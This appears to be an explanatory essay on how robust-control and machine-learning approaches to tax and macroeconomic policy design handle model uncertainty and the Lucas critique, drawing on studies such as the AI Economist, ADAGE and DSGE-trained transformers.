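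Vairo's workers use lotteries to exploit tax rates that fall as income rises. The AI Economist's agents also exploited falling rates, by bunching their income into certain periods. Because those agents were ordinary and self-interested, their behaviour supports Vairo's view that the case for progressive taxes does not rest entirely on the maxmin rule.

### The doubt and the decision rule both matter

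A flat tax of 0.62 suits the average elasticity. Averaging over the two elasticities gives a higher rate and maxmin gives a lower one, although the uncertainty about the elasticity is the same in both cases.

The income-tax studies show that changing the doubt can matter just as much.

| Study | What the government doubts | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockwood and colleagues | How strongly people respond | Average | Top rates rise by 5 to 7 points |
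| Bhandari and colleagues | How many high earners there are | Worst case, with a penalty | Top rates fall, eventually to zero |
| Vairo | What ways of earning people have | Worst case | Marginal rates never fall with income |

Two of these robust policies conflict. The schedule in Bhandari and colleagues' draft falls from 55% to 40% between $250,000 and $5 million, and falling rates make risky income attractive to Vairo's workers. A schedule that protects the budget against a shortage of high earners would therefore expose it to high earners who gamble or shift their income between years.

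Anyone who trains a policy designer has to choose which uncertainty to guard against and which decision rule to use. An adversary that controls the number of skilled agents would probably push top rates down, while one that gives agents new ways to move income around would penalise tax schedules whose rates fall as income rises. Calling a learned tax "robust" without stating the uncertainty and the rule tells readers little about which way the tax has moved, or why.

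### When reality is better than the model

A worst-case designer is at a particular disadvantage if its nominal model is already too pessimistic. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, found this when they trained programs to invest in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In Q-learning, a program estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. The robust version makes these estimates as if the next day's return came from the worst distribution within a certain distance of the simulator's distribution. Each program could invest any multiple of 25% of its money in the index, up to 100%, or bet the same amounts against it.

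The researchers trained the programs on a simulator fitted to past prices, then tested them on new simulated prices and on the real index from 2021 to 2025. The returns below are annual log returns, averaged over five training runs. The robust row gives the range across five settings of the method.

| Strategy | Return in simulator | Return on real index | Largest fall in value on real index |
|---|---|---|---|
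| Hold the index | 10.1% | 12.3% | 25% |
| Ordinary program | 23.1% | 7.9% | 18% |
| Robust programs | 13.1% to 19.1% | 6.2% to 7.9% | 11% to 15% |

In the simulator, the robust programs trailed the ordinary one by between 4 and 10 points a year. On the real index, the gap was less than 2 points. Most of the profit they gave up existed only in the simulator. Simulation can therefore greatly overstate how much performance is lost to robustness, because the nominal policy's score includes whatever it gains from the simulator's errors.

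The robust programs reduced risk, and four of the five settings earned more per unit of risk than the ordinary program. But every program earned less than an investor who held the index. Lu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a simulator that understated the market's growth by about a fifth. The programs already held too little of the index, and robustness moved them further towards caution, which the paper calls "the wrong direction" when the market does better than the model.

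A second experiment, with five company shares, shows a more useful kind of caution. The programs had to stay fully invested, so they could limit risk only by spreading their money. The ordinary program often put most of its money into one company, and earned 19.2% a year in the simulator but 6.6% on real prices. Robust programs with a large uncertainty set held all five shares, and earned about 10% to 11% in the simulator and 11% to 12% on real prices. Those with a small set did worse than the ordinary program on real prices. None matched an equal split between the five shares, rebalanced daily, which earned 14.6% and required no training.

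Lu and colleagues also used a simple betting game to study when robustness is worthwhile. A program sees a number between 0 and 1 and can bet that the next one will be higher, bet that it will be lower, or not bet. It has only five sample numbers to estimate the odds from. The researchers varied the penalty for a wrong bet relative to the reward for a right one.

| Penalty for a wrong bet | Ordinary program | Robust program |
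|---|---|---|
| Equal to the reward | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| 5 times as large | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| 10 times as large | −0.009 | 0.031 |

Robustness reduced the average reward per bet under the true odds by about 10% when errors were symmetric, and helped only when mistakes lost more than successes earned.

A government can ask the same question about its own errors. In the flat-tax example, the cautious mistake is more expensive, because setting the tax too low for the less elastic population loses more revenue than setting it too high for the more elastic one. That might well change if high taxes could drive firms abroad for good.

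### Who pays for the protection

The price of robustness is a single number for the whole of society, but the losses fall unevenly. In Bhandari and colleagues' 2023 draft, robust taxes raise output by about 2% and cut transfers to the lowest-income households by about 7%. If the government takes its doubts more seriously, the top rate can fall to 30%, output rises by 10% and those transfers fall by half. If high earners then turn out to be as numerous as the nominal model predicts, the poorest households will have lost transfers, and the richest will have had a tax cut, to guard against a shortage of high earners that did not happen.

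A more progressive schedule can also hurt the poorest. If the budget must balance at every elasticity, Lockwood and colleagues' robust schedule raises the grant from $25,916 to $26,104 when the elasticity is 0.1, but cuts it from $16,735 to $15,997 when the elasticity is 1.5. Weighted by the economists' probabilities, the grant falls by about $226. Low earners benefit from lower marginal rates on incomes below about $50,000, but people who earn nothing have only the grant, so they lose on average, and the largest cuts come when the grant is already small.

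Monetary policy similarly helps some people and hurts others. The bank that lets inflation rise by 0.8 points to protect output helps workers who might have lost their jobs, but hurts people who live on fixed pensions.

Maxmin doesn't prevent any of this, because the worst case for total welfare may not be the worst case for the people who are worst off. Suppose that policy A gives the poor 10 and the rich 20 if one model is right, and 8 and 12 if the other is. Policy B gives the poor 5 and the rich 19 in either case. Maxmin on total welfare selects B, because B's total is always 24 while A's can fall to 20. But the poor are worse off under B whichever model is right.

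The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society by its worst-off members, which is a maxmin rule for people. Lockwood and colleagues compare it with Hansen and Sargent's maxmin rule for models, but a designer can adopt either rule without the other. To protect the poor against errors in its model, a government has to apply both and maximize the welfare of the worst-off group under the model that is worst for that group. In the example, the government would choose A, which never gives the poor less than 8.

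## Whether training on many models answers the Lucas critique

A government pays for robustness in the hope that its policy will still work when people change their behaviour. Lucas's objection was that people change it because of the policy, so a model that describes them well under the old policy can be wrong about the new one. The case that training on many models answers him has four premises:

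1. People's responses come from stable traits, such as preferences and abilities, which the policy does not change.
2. The uncertainty set includes people with the true traits.
3. The simulated people work out afresh what to do under every policy the designer tries.
4. Training exposes the policies that fail, so the designer can reject them.

If all four are true, the designer has tested its policy on simulated people who respond as real people will, and the objection fails. Whether they are true depends on what the designer has got wrong about people.

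| What differs from the model | Example | What would prepare the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Extra income matters less to people than the model assumes | A wide enough range of random draws |
| Decision rule | People respond to their average tax rate instead of the marginal one | An ensemble that includes this rule |
| Options, norms or trust | A tax rise leads advisers to invent a new shelter | A simulator in which people can discover it |

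Parameters and decision rules can be wrong before the policy changes anything, and a programmer can add alternatives to the uncertainty set. But a structural response, such as the new shelter, does not exist until the policy causes it.

A policy can also move people from one decision rule to another. A household that ignores a 20% tax may hire an accountant when the rate reaches 60%. If an ensemble contains habit-followers and careful optimizers, and every tax is tested on each group separately, no simulated household ever makes that switch.

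### Why random habits are not enough

Suppose a programmer creates a million simulated people who each work a fixed number of hours, drawn at random, whatever the tax. The tax never changes what they earn, so the best tax for each of them is 100%. Averaging, maxmin and minimax regret all lead to that rate. The simulated people vary widely in how many hours they work, but the population contains no information about how a tax affects work.

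The same problem arises when a designer randomizes a response that economists have estimated from past data. Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, give a standard version of Lucas's argument, which fits a subsidy for business investment. Let x be the subsidy and y the investment:

x_t = λ·x_(t−1) + surprise

y_(t+1) = γ·(the subsidy that firms expect next year) + noise

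Here λ measures how long subsidies last, and γ measures how strongly firms respond to the subsidy they expect. Firms that understand the policy expect a subsidy of λ·x_t, so in the data, investment responds to today's subsidy with strength λγ. If λ is 0.5 and γ is 0.8, each dollar of subsidy is followed by 40 cents of investment. If the government makes subsidies last longer, raising λ to 0.9, the response rises to 72 cents.

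A designer that draws the response at random between 30 and 50 cents never encounters this. Even if the range is widened to 80 cents, the designer can't learn that longer-lasting subsidies cause the stronger response, because the draws don't depend on the policy. To learn that, it has to draw γ and recalculate λγ for every policy it tries.

The agents in the AI Economist and in ADAGE, a framework by Evans and colleagues, do this by taking the policy as an input. One test of ADAGE also varies how much a trader values profit and market share when it sets the gap between its buying and selling prices. A single network that received this preference as an input behaved much like five networks trained separately, one for each preference. However, the single network had been trained on all five preferences, and the other traders followed fixed rules.

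ADAGE can also fit a decision rule to human data. In an experiment where producers guess the next price of a good, real people cause wider price swings than perfectly rational producers would. Evans and colleagues penalised their simulated producers for processing information, and used the program to find the size of the penalty. This reduced the average error in matching the experimental prices from 0.013 to 0.005. However, the researchers had already chosen the form of the limitation, so the program only had to find a number.

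In the tax test, households choose only how many hours to work and how much to save. They can recalculate both for every tax, but they cannot find another way to respond. Evans and colleagues say only that the approach "helps mitigate" the Lucas critique, which is fairer than the claim by Zheng and colleagues that the AI Economist does not suffer from it.

### Learning how people respond to a new policy

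Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, measured how badly a program can fail if it has learned behaviour under only one policy. Xu used dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead and their plans must be consistent with one another. Xu trained neural networks to predict the next quarter in such an economy, then changed the government's policy.

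Under the original policy, the networks' prediction errors, scaled by each variable's ordinary variation, were below 0.1. After government spending became higher and more persistent, a transformer's error rose to 2.91. Xu then solved the DSGE model again under many different policies, so that households and firms changed their plans, and trained another transformer on a mixture of the results, using no more data than before. The error fell to 0.30.

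The errors fell by a factor of 10 to 280 in economies where the new policy changed normal conditions, for example by raising unemployment benefits or introducing a carbon tax. Where the policy mainly damped fluctuations, the errors were already small, and the wider training sometimes increased them.

These results support recalculating people's responses for every policy. They do not show that the networks can handle a policy unlike any in training, because the test policies lay within the range used to produce the wider data. Xu acknowledges this and leaves a stricter test for later work. The DSGE models also assume that preferences and technology stay the same when the policy changes, so the experiment does not test this assumption.

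A rough recalculation may not be enough, either. Xu tested a simplified, linear solution of the correct model on shocks five times the usual size. It had an error of about 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a basic neural network trained only on ordinary shocks. The more flexible networks had errors above 3. Simulated households are usually neural networks too, and could fail in the same way under extreme taxes.

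In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, a post on the blog Arpitrage, Gupta and Imas asked whether a transformer could learn enough from simulated data to predict the effects of a new policy. They used a New Keynesian model, a common model of how interest rates affect output and inflation, and tested the transformer on parameter values that were not in its training data. Over 50 periods, its predictions followed output, inflation and interest rates closely but slightly underestimated the extremes.

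It was less reliable at tracing the effects of a single shock. It usually predicted their initial direction and rough size, but its later predictions swung back and forth too much and sometimes had the wrong sign. A linear model of the kind Lucas criticised had about ten times the squared error in forecasting.

Gupta and Imas later added that this comparison was uneven. The transformer had received the economy's parameters and shocks, so its inputs in effect included the new policy. In a follow-up, a transformer given only the economic data still did better than a Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring a system's hidden state. They conclude that transformers weaken the critique in practice but "do not abolish" it. They also say the experiment cannot show whether the predictions would survive an extreme policy or a change in the relationships between the variables, and a structural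 response would be such a change.

*Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) also trains a transformer on data from a macroeconomic model, mixed with real observations. It tests forecasts rather than policy changes, so it does not answer Lucas's objection.

Even when simulated people recalculate their behaviour in response to a policy, training may not expose the policies that fail, because it can settle on an equilibrium that makes the designer's policy look better than it is. Evans and colleagues approximate people's best responses and leave the theory of convergence to others. Better algorithms and more computing power could reduce this problem, but would not add behaviour that the simulator leaves out.

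### When the elasticity depends on the tax system

The elasticity of income depends partly on the tax system, but the flat-tax example treated it as a trait, as if some people simply respond strongly to taxes and others weakly. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, write that the elasticity "can be thought of as a policy choice". People can respond to a tax by working less, but also by claiming deductions, taking part of their pay as untaxed benefits, or evading the tax. How easily they can do these things depends on what the law allows and how well the government enforces it.

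The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top tax rate on personal income below the rate on company profits. Many businesses then changed their legal form so that their owners paid personal tax on the profits. This switch accounted for part of the surge in top personal incomes after the reform. An economist who attributed the whole surge to extra work would have greatly overestimated how much people's effort depends on taxes.

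A simulator with the correct elasticity can still recommend the wrong tax, because revenue also depends on whether income that leaves the tax base is taxed elsewhere. Saez and colleagues consider a small rise in the top US tax rate when the elasticity is 0.5. If none of the income that leaves is taxed elsewhere, people's responses wipe out 43% of the extra revenue the government would otherwise collect. If half of it is taxed elsewhere at 30%, the loss is 25%, and the top rate that raises the most revenue increases from 55.6% to 62.2%.

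Kopczuk (2003), in *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income*, found evidence of this in US tax returns from the 1980s. The study models the elasticity of reported income as

ε + β·γ

where γ is the share of income that a person can deduct, ε is the elasticity without any deductions, and β is the effect of deductions on it. The data showed that the elasticity did depend on the available deductions. Kopczuk estimates that the 1986 reform reduced the economic cost of raising another dollar of revenue by 2 cents, about half of it by making more income taxable and half by cutting rates.

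A robust designer that searches only over tax rates can respond to a high elasticity by lowering the tax when closing loopholes would raise more revenue. Suppose people have an elasticity of 1 because the law has many loopholes. The designer lowers the tax to 0.50 and raises 0.25, the most that any tax rate can raise while the loopholes remain. If closing them reduced the elasticity to 0.25, a tax of 0.80 would raise 0.535.

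A programmer could respond by adding deductions to the simulator and letting the simulated people choose among them. The simulation would then produce the elasticity instead of taking it as an input. But it would still need some fixed cost of sheltering income, and a higher tax gives advisers a reason to invent cheaper shelters. Modelling the advisers would require assumptions about how inventive they are. A more detailed simulator can capture more of the policy's effect on behaviour, but it always takes something as fixed.

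### A tax that people can escape

Suppose the real elasticity is 0.25 and an adviser starts selling a device that moves half of a person's income out of the government's reach. People earn the same total income as before, and the device saves them half their tax. If it costs 0.24 of what a person would earn without any tax, it becomes worth buying once the tax rate passes about 0.60. If competition brings the price down to 0.19, the threshold falls to about 0.45.

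The three designers have trained on elasticities of 0.25 and 1, and none of their simulated people can buy the device. The table shows the revenue from each designer's tax.

| Rule | Tax rate | No device | Threshold of 0.60 | Threshold of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal weights | 0.68 | 0.511 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Minimax regret | 0.67 | 0.507 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Maxmin | 0.50 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.210 |
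| Best possible tax | varies | 0.535 | 0.477 | 0.388 |

With a threshold of 0.60, averaging and minimax regret lose half their revenue. Maxmin loses nothing, but only by luck. It gave 0.50 because the uncertainty set included people with an elasticity of 1, which has nothing to do with the device. If the highest elasticity in the set had been 0.5, maxmin would have given 0.67 and lost revenue too.

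With a threshold of 0.45, all three fail, and maxmin raises the least because people have already moved half their income and its lower rate collects less from the other half.

Giving a 4% probability to a device with a threshold of 0.60, whichever elasticity is correct, would be enough to lower the averaging designer's tax from 0.68 to 0.60 and so protect it against the device. If the device turns out not to exist, the lower tax reduces average revenue by less than 2%. The designers failed because their programmer gave the device no probability, so listing ways in which people might escape a tax could help more than adding another thousand random populations.

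Norms and trust are harder to put on such a list. Suppose a government announces a tax for one year only and then renews it. People may not believe the next announcement of a temporary tax, and some may feel less obliged to pay. If every training run starts with people who have never been misled, the designer will learn that broken promises raise revenue without reducing trust or willingness to pay.

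### People who have planned for a change of policy

Marcellino and Salmon challenge the critique itself. They point out that Lucas assumed rational people but did not explain why the government would change its policy, which fully rational people would want to know. If they understood, for example, that the government raises taxes whenever its debt grows too large, they would see a tax rise as another event under a familiar rule. Their plans would already include a response to it, so an economist who had estimated those plans correctly could keep using the estimates.

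How far this helps depends on what counts as a change of policy. The government might set a new value for an existing tax, adopt a new rule for setting it, or introduce a tax that has never existed. Marcellino and Salmon say that the critique does not apply to an entirely new instrument, because an old model can't simulate something it doesn't include. But a programmer can easily add a wealth tax to a simulator, and the program will then produce a recommendation even if the simulated people don't respond to the tax realistically.

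Even if people had such complete plans, past data would not show what they planned to do under an untried policy. Marcellino and Salmon attribute a similar view to Sims, that a model might be sound in theory but poorly estimated because past policies had varied too little. The argument from complete plans also leaves little room for policy advice, because if people have correctly foreseen every decision a government will make, the government has nothing left to choose.

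Their other argument assumes that people, rather than the policymaker, follow robust rules. Take a household that spends a fixed share of its savings each year and wants to keep the balance at $10,000. It could work out the yearly contribution this requires under present taxes, and stick to it. If a new tax then takes 20% of every contribution, its savings settle at $8,000. Or it could follow this rule:

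contribution = g₁·(sum of past shortfalls) + g₂·(current shortfall)

As long as savings are below the target, the sum keeps growing and the household contributes more. Savings return to $10,000 under the new tax, and the household doesn't need to know the tax rate or change g₁ and g₂. More generally, people could use maxmin to choose one rule for a set of policies the government might adopt, and keep that rule whichever policy it adopts.

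If people behave like this, a model of their rule would stay accurate under some policy changes. But their actions still change. In the example, the household ends up contributing 25% more than before, so a designer given only its past contributions would mispredict the response. And a household with a stable savings rule can still buy a tax shelter when one becomes available.

Marcellino and Salmon concede that the critique applies again if the government chooses a policy outside the set that people have prepared for. A designer that searches for untried policies is especially likely to choose one. They treat this as an empirical question and recommend testing whether people's estimated responses stay the same when policy changes. A government could run this test on its behavioural model before training a designer on it, although passing would show only that responses stay the same under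 policy changes like those in the data.

### Improving the simulator where the policy will use it

If nobody can list every structural response in advance, a government can at least look for the simulator's errors in the places where they would do most harm. In their work on policy-aware simulators, Dann and colleagues do this by trying to

minimize over simulators: the largest difference between a policy's real and simulated results, over all policies

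Their method repeats three steps:

1. A program called a critic compares real and simulated outcomes to find where they differ most.
2. A second program earns a reward for reaching those situations in the real environment, and collects data there.
3. The simulator trains on the new data.

Dann and colleagues tested this on standard control tasks, using one computer simulation in place of the real world. In five tasks, the method reduced errors in the most sensitive situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. For a swinging pendulum, the simulator's average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, but its error in sensitive situations, where accuracy mattered, fell from 0.178 to 0.081.

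In a further test, new controllers trained entirely inside the learned simulators came close to the best possible results in all four tasks. Controllers trained in an ordinary simulator failed in three of them.

This method could find a missing mechanism such as the tax shelter, because it compares the simulator with real behaviour. But it needs real data about the policies that might fail. Each simulator in the controller test had used a million steps in the "real" environment, and Dann and colleagues note that their guarantees do not hold if the data don't cover the situations that an exploitative policy would reach. A government can't try a million taxes, but it could run a pilot of the one the designer recommends. If the designer recommends a rate of 0.68, a pilot at that rate would test the recommendation more directly than another study of existing taxes.

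### Trials, monitoring and simple rules

A government can also approach a new policy in stages. Suppose it raises the tax from 0.40 in yearly steps of 0.05, and people buy the device once the tax exceeds 0.60. Revenue rises every year until the tax reaches 0.65, when revenue drops from 0.48 to 0.25. The government then knows roughly where the threshold is and can go back. If it had gone straight to 0.68, it would have known from the poor revenue that something was wrong, but not how far to retreat.

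Introducing a policy in stages works best when people respond quickly and their early behaviour is a good guide to their long-term behaviour. Saez and colleagues report that studies of taxable income have mostly covered responses over one to five years, and cannot convincingly identify very long-term effects. A tax can take decades to change how much wealth people accumulate. Early data can also exaggerate the response. When Bill Clinton won the 1992 election on a promise to raise top tax rates, many high earners shifted income from later years into 1992, so their reported incomes were temporarily low after the tax rose in 1993.

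Monitoring can detect slower responses because it continues after the trial, but the government has to watch more than total revenue. Suppose it sets a tax of 0.68 and collects 0.256 because people have bought the device. If its model contains only elasticities, the government will conclude that the elasticity is about 0.86 and cut the tax to 0.54. It expects this to raise 0.28, but people stop using the device and it collects 0.44. This error is evidence that the model is wrong, but the government may not investigate it closely because revenue was higher than expected. Data on company profits or money held abroad could have revealed the device directly.

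Revision may also come too late. If people have already paid for the device and can keep using it for free, they have no reason to stop when the tax falls, so the tax raises only 0.22 after it is cut to 0.54. Trust may return even more slowly, and a government that keeps revising its taxes may lose more of it.

Simple rules can prevent some responses without anyone having to detect them. Kopczuk describes a simple income tax as one with few deductions, and the evidence from the 1980s suggests that such a tax gives people fewer ways to reduce what they owe. A designer that had to tax all kinds of income alike, at rates that never fall as income rises, would have less freedom to raise simulated welfare, but it would also leave people fewer differences in tax treatment to exploit, such as the falling rates that rewarded income bunching in the AI Economist.

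Simplicity has to apply to the whole tax system. The 1986 reform removed many deductions from the US personal income tax, but it also opened a gap between personal and company tax rates that businesses later exploited. A simple tax can also be too high. The flat tax of 0.68 has no brackets or deductions, but people would escape it by buying the device, so a government would need to introduce it in stages and monitor where the income goes.
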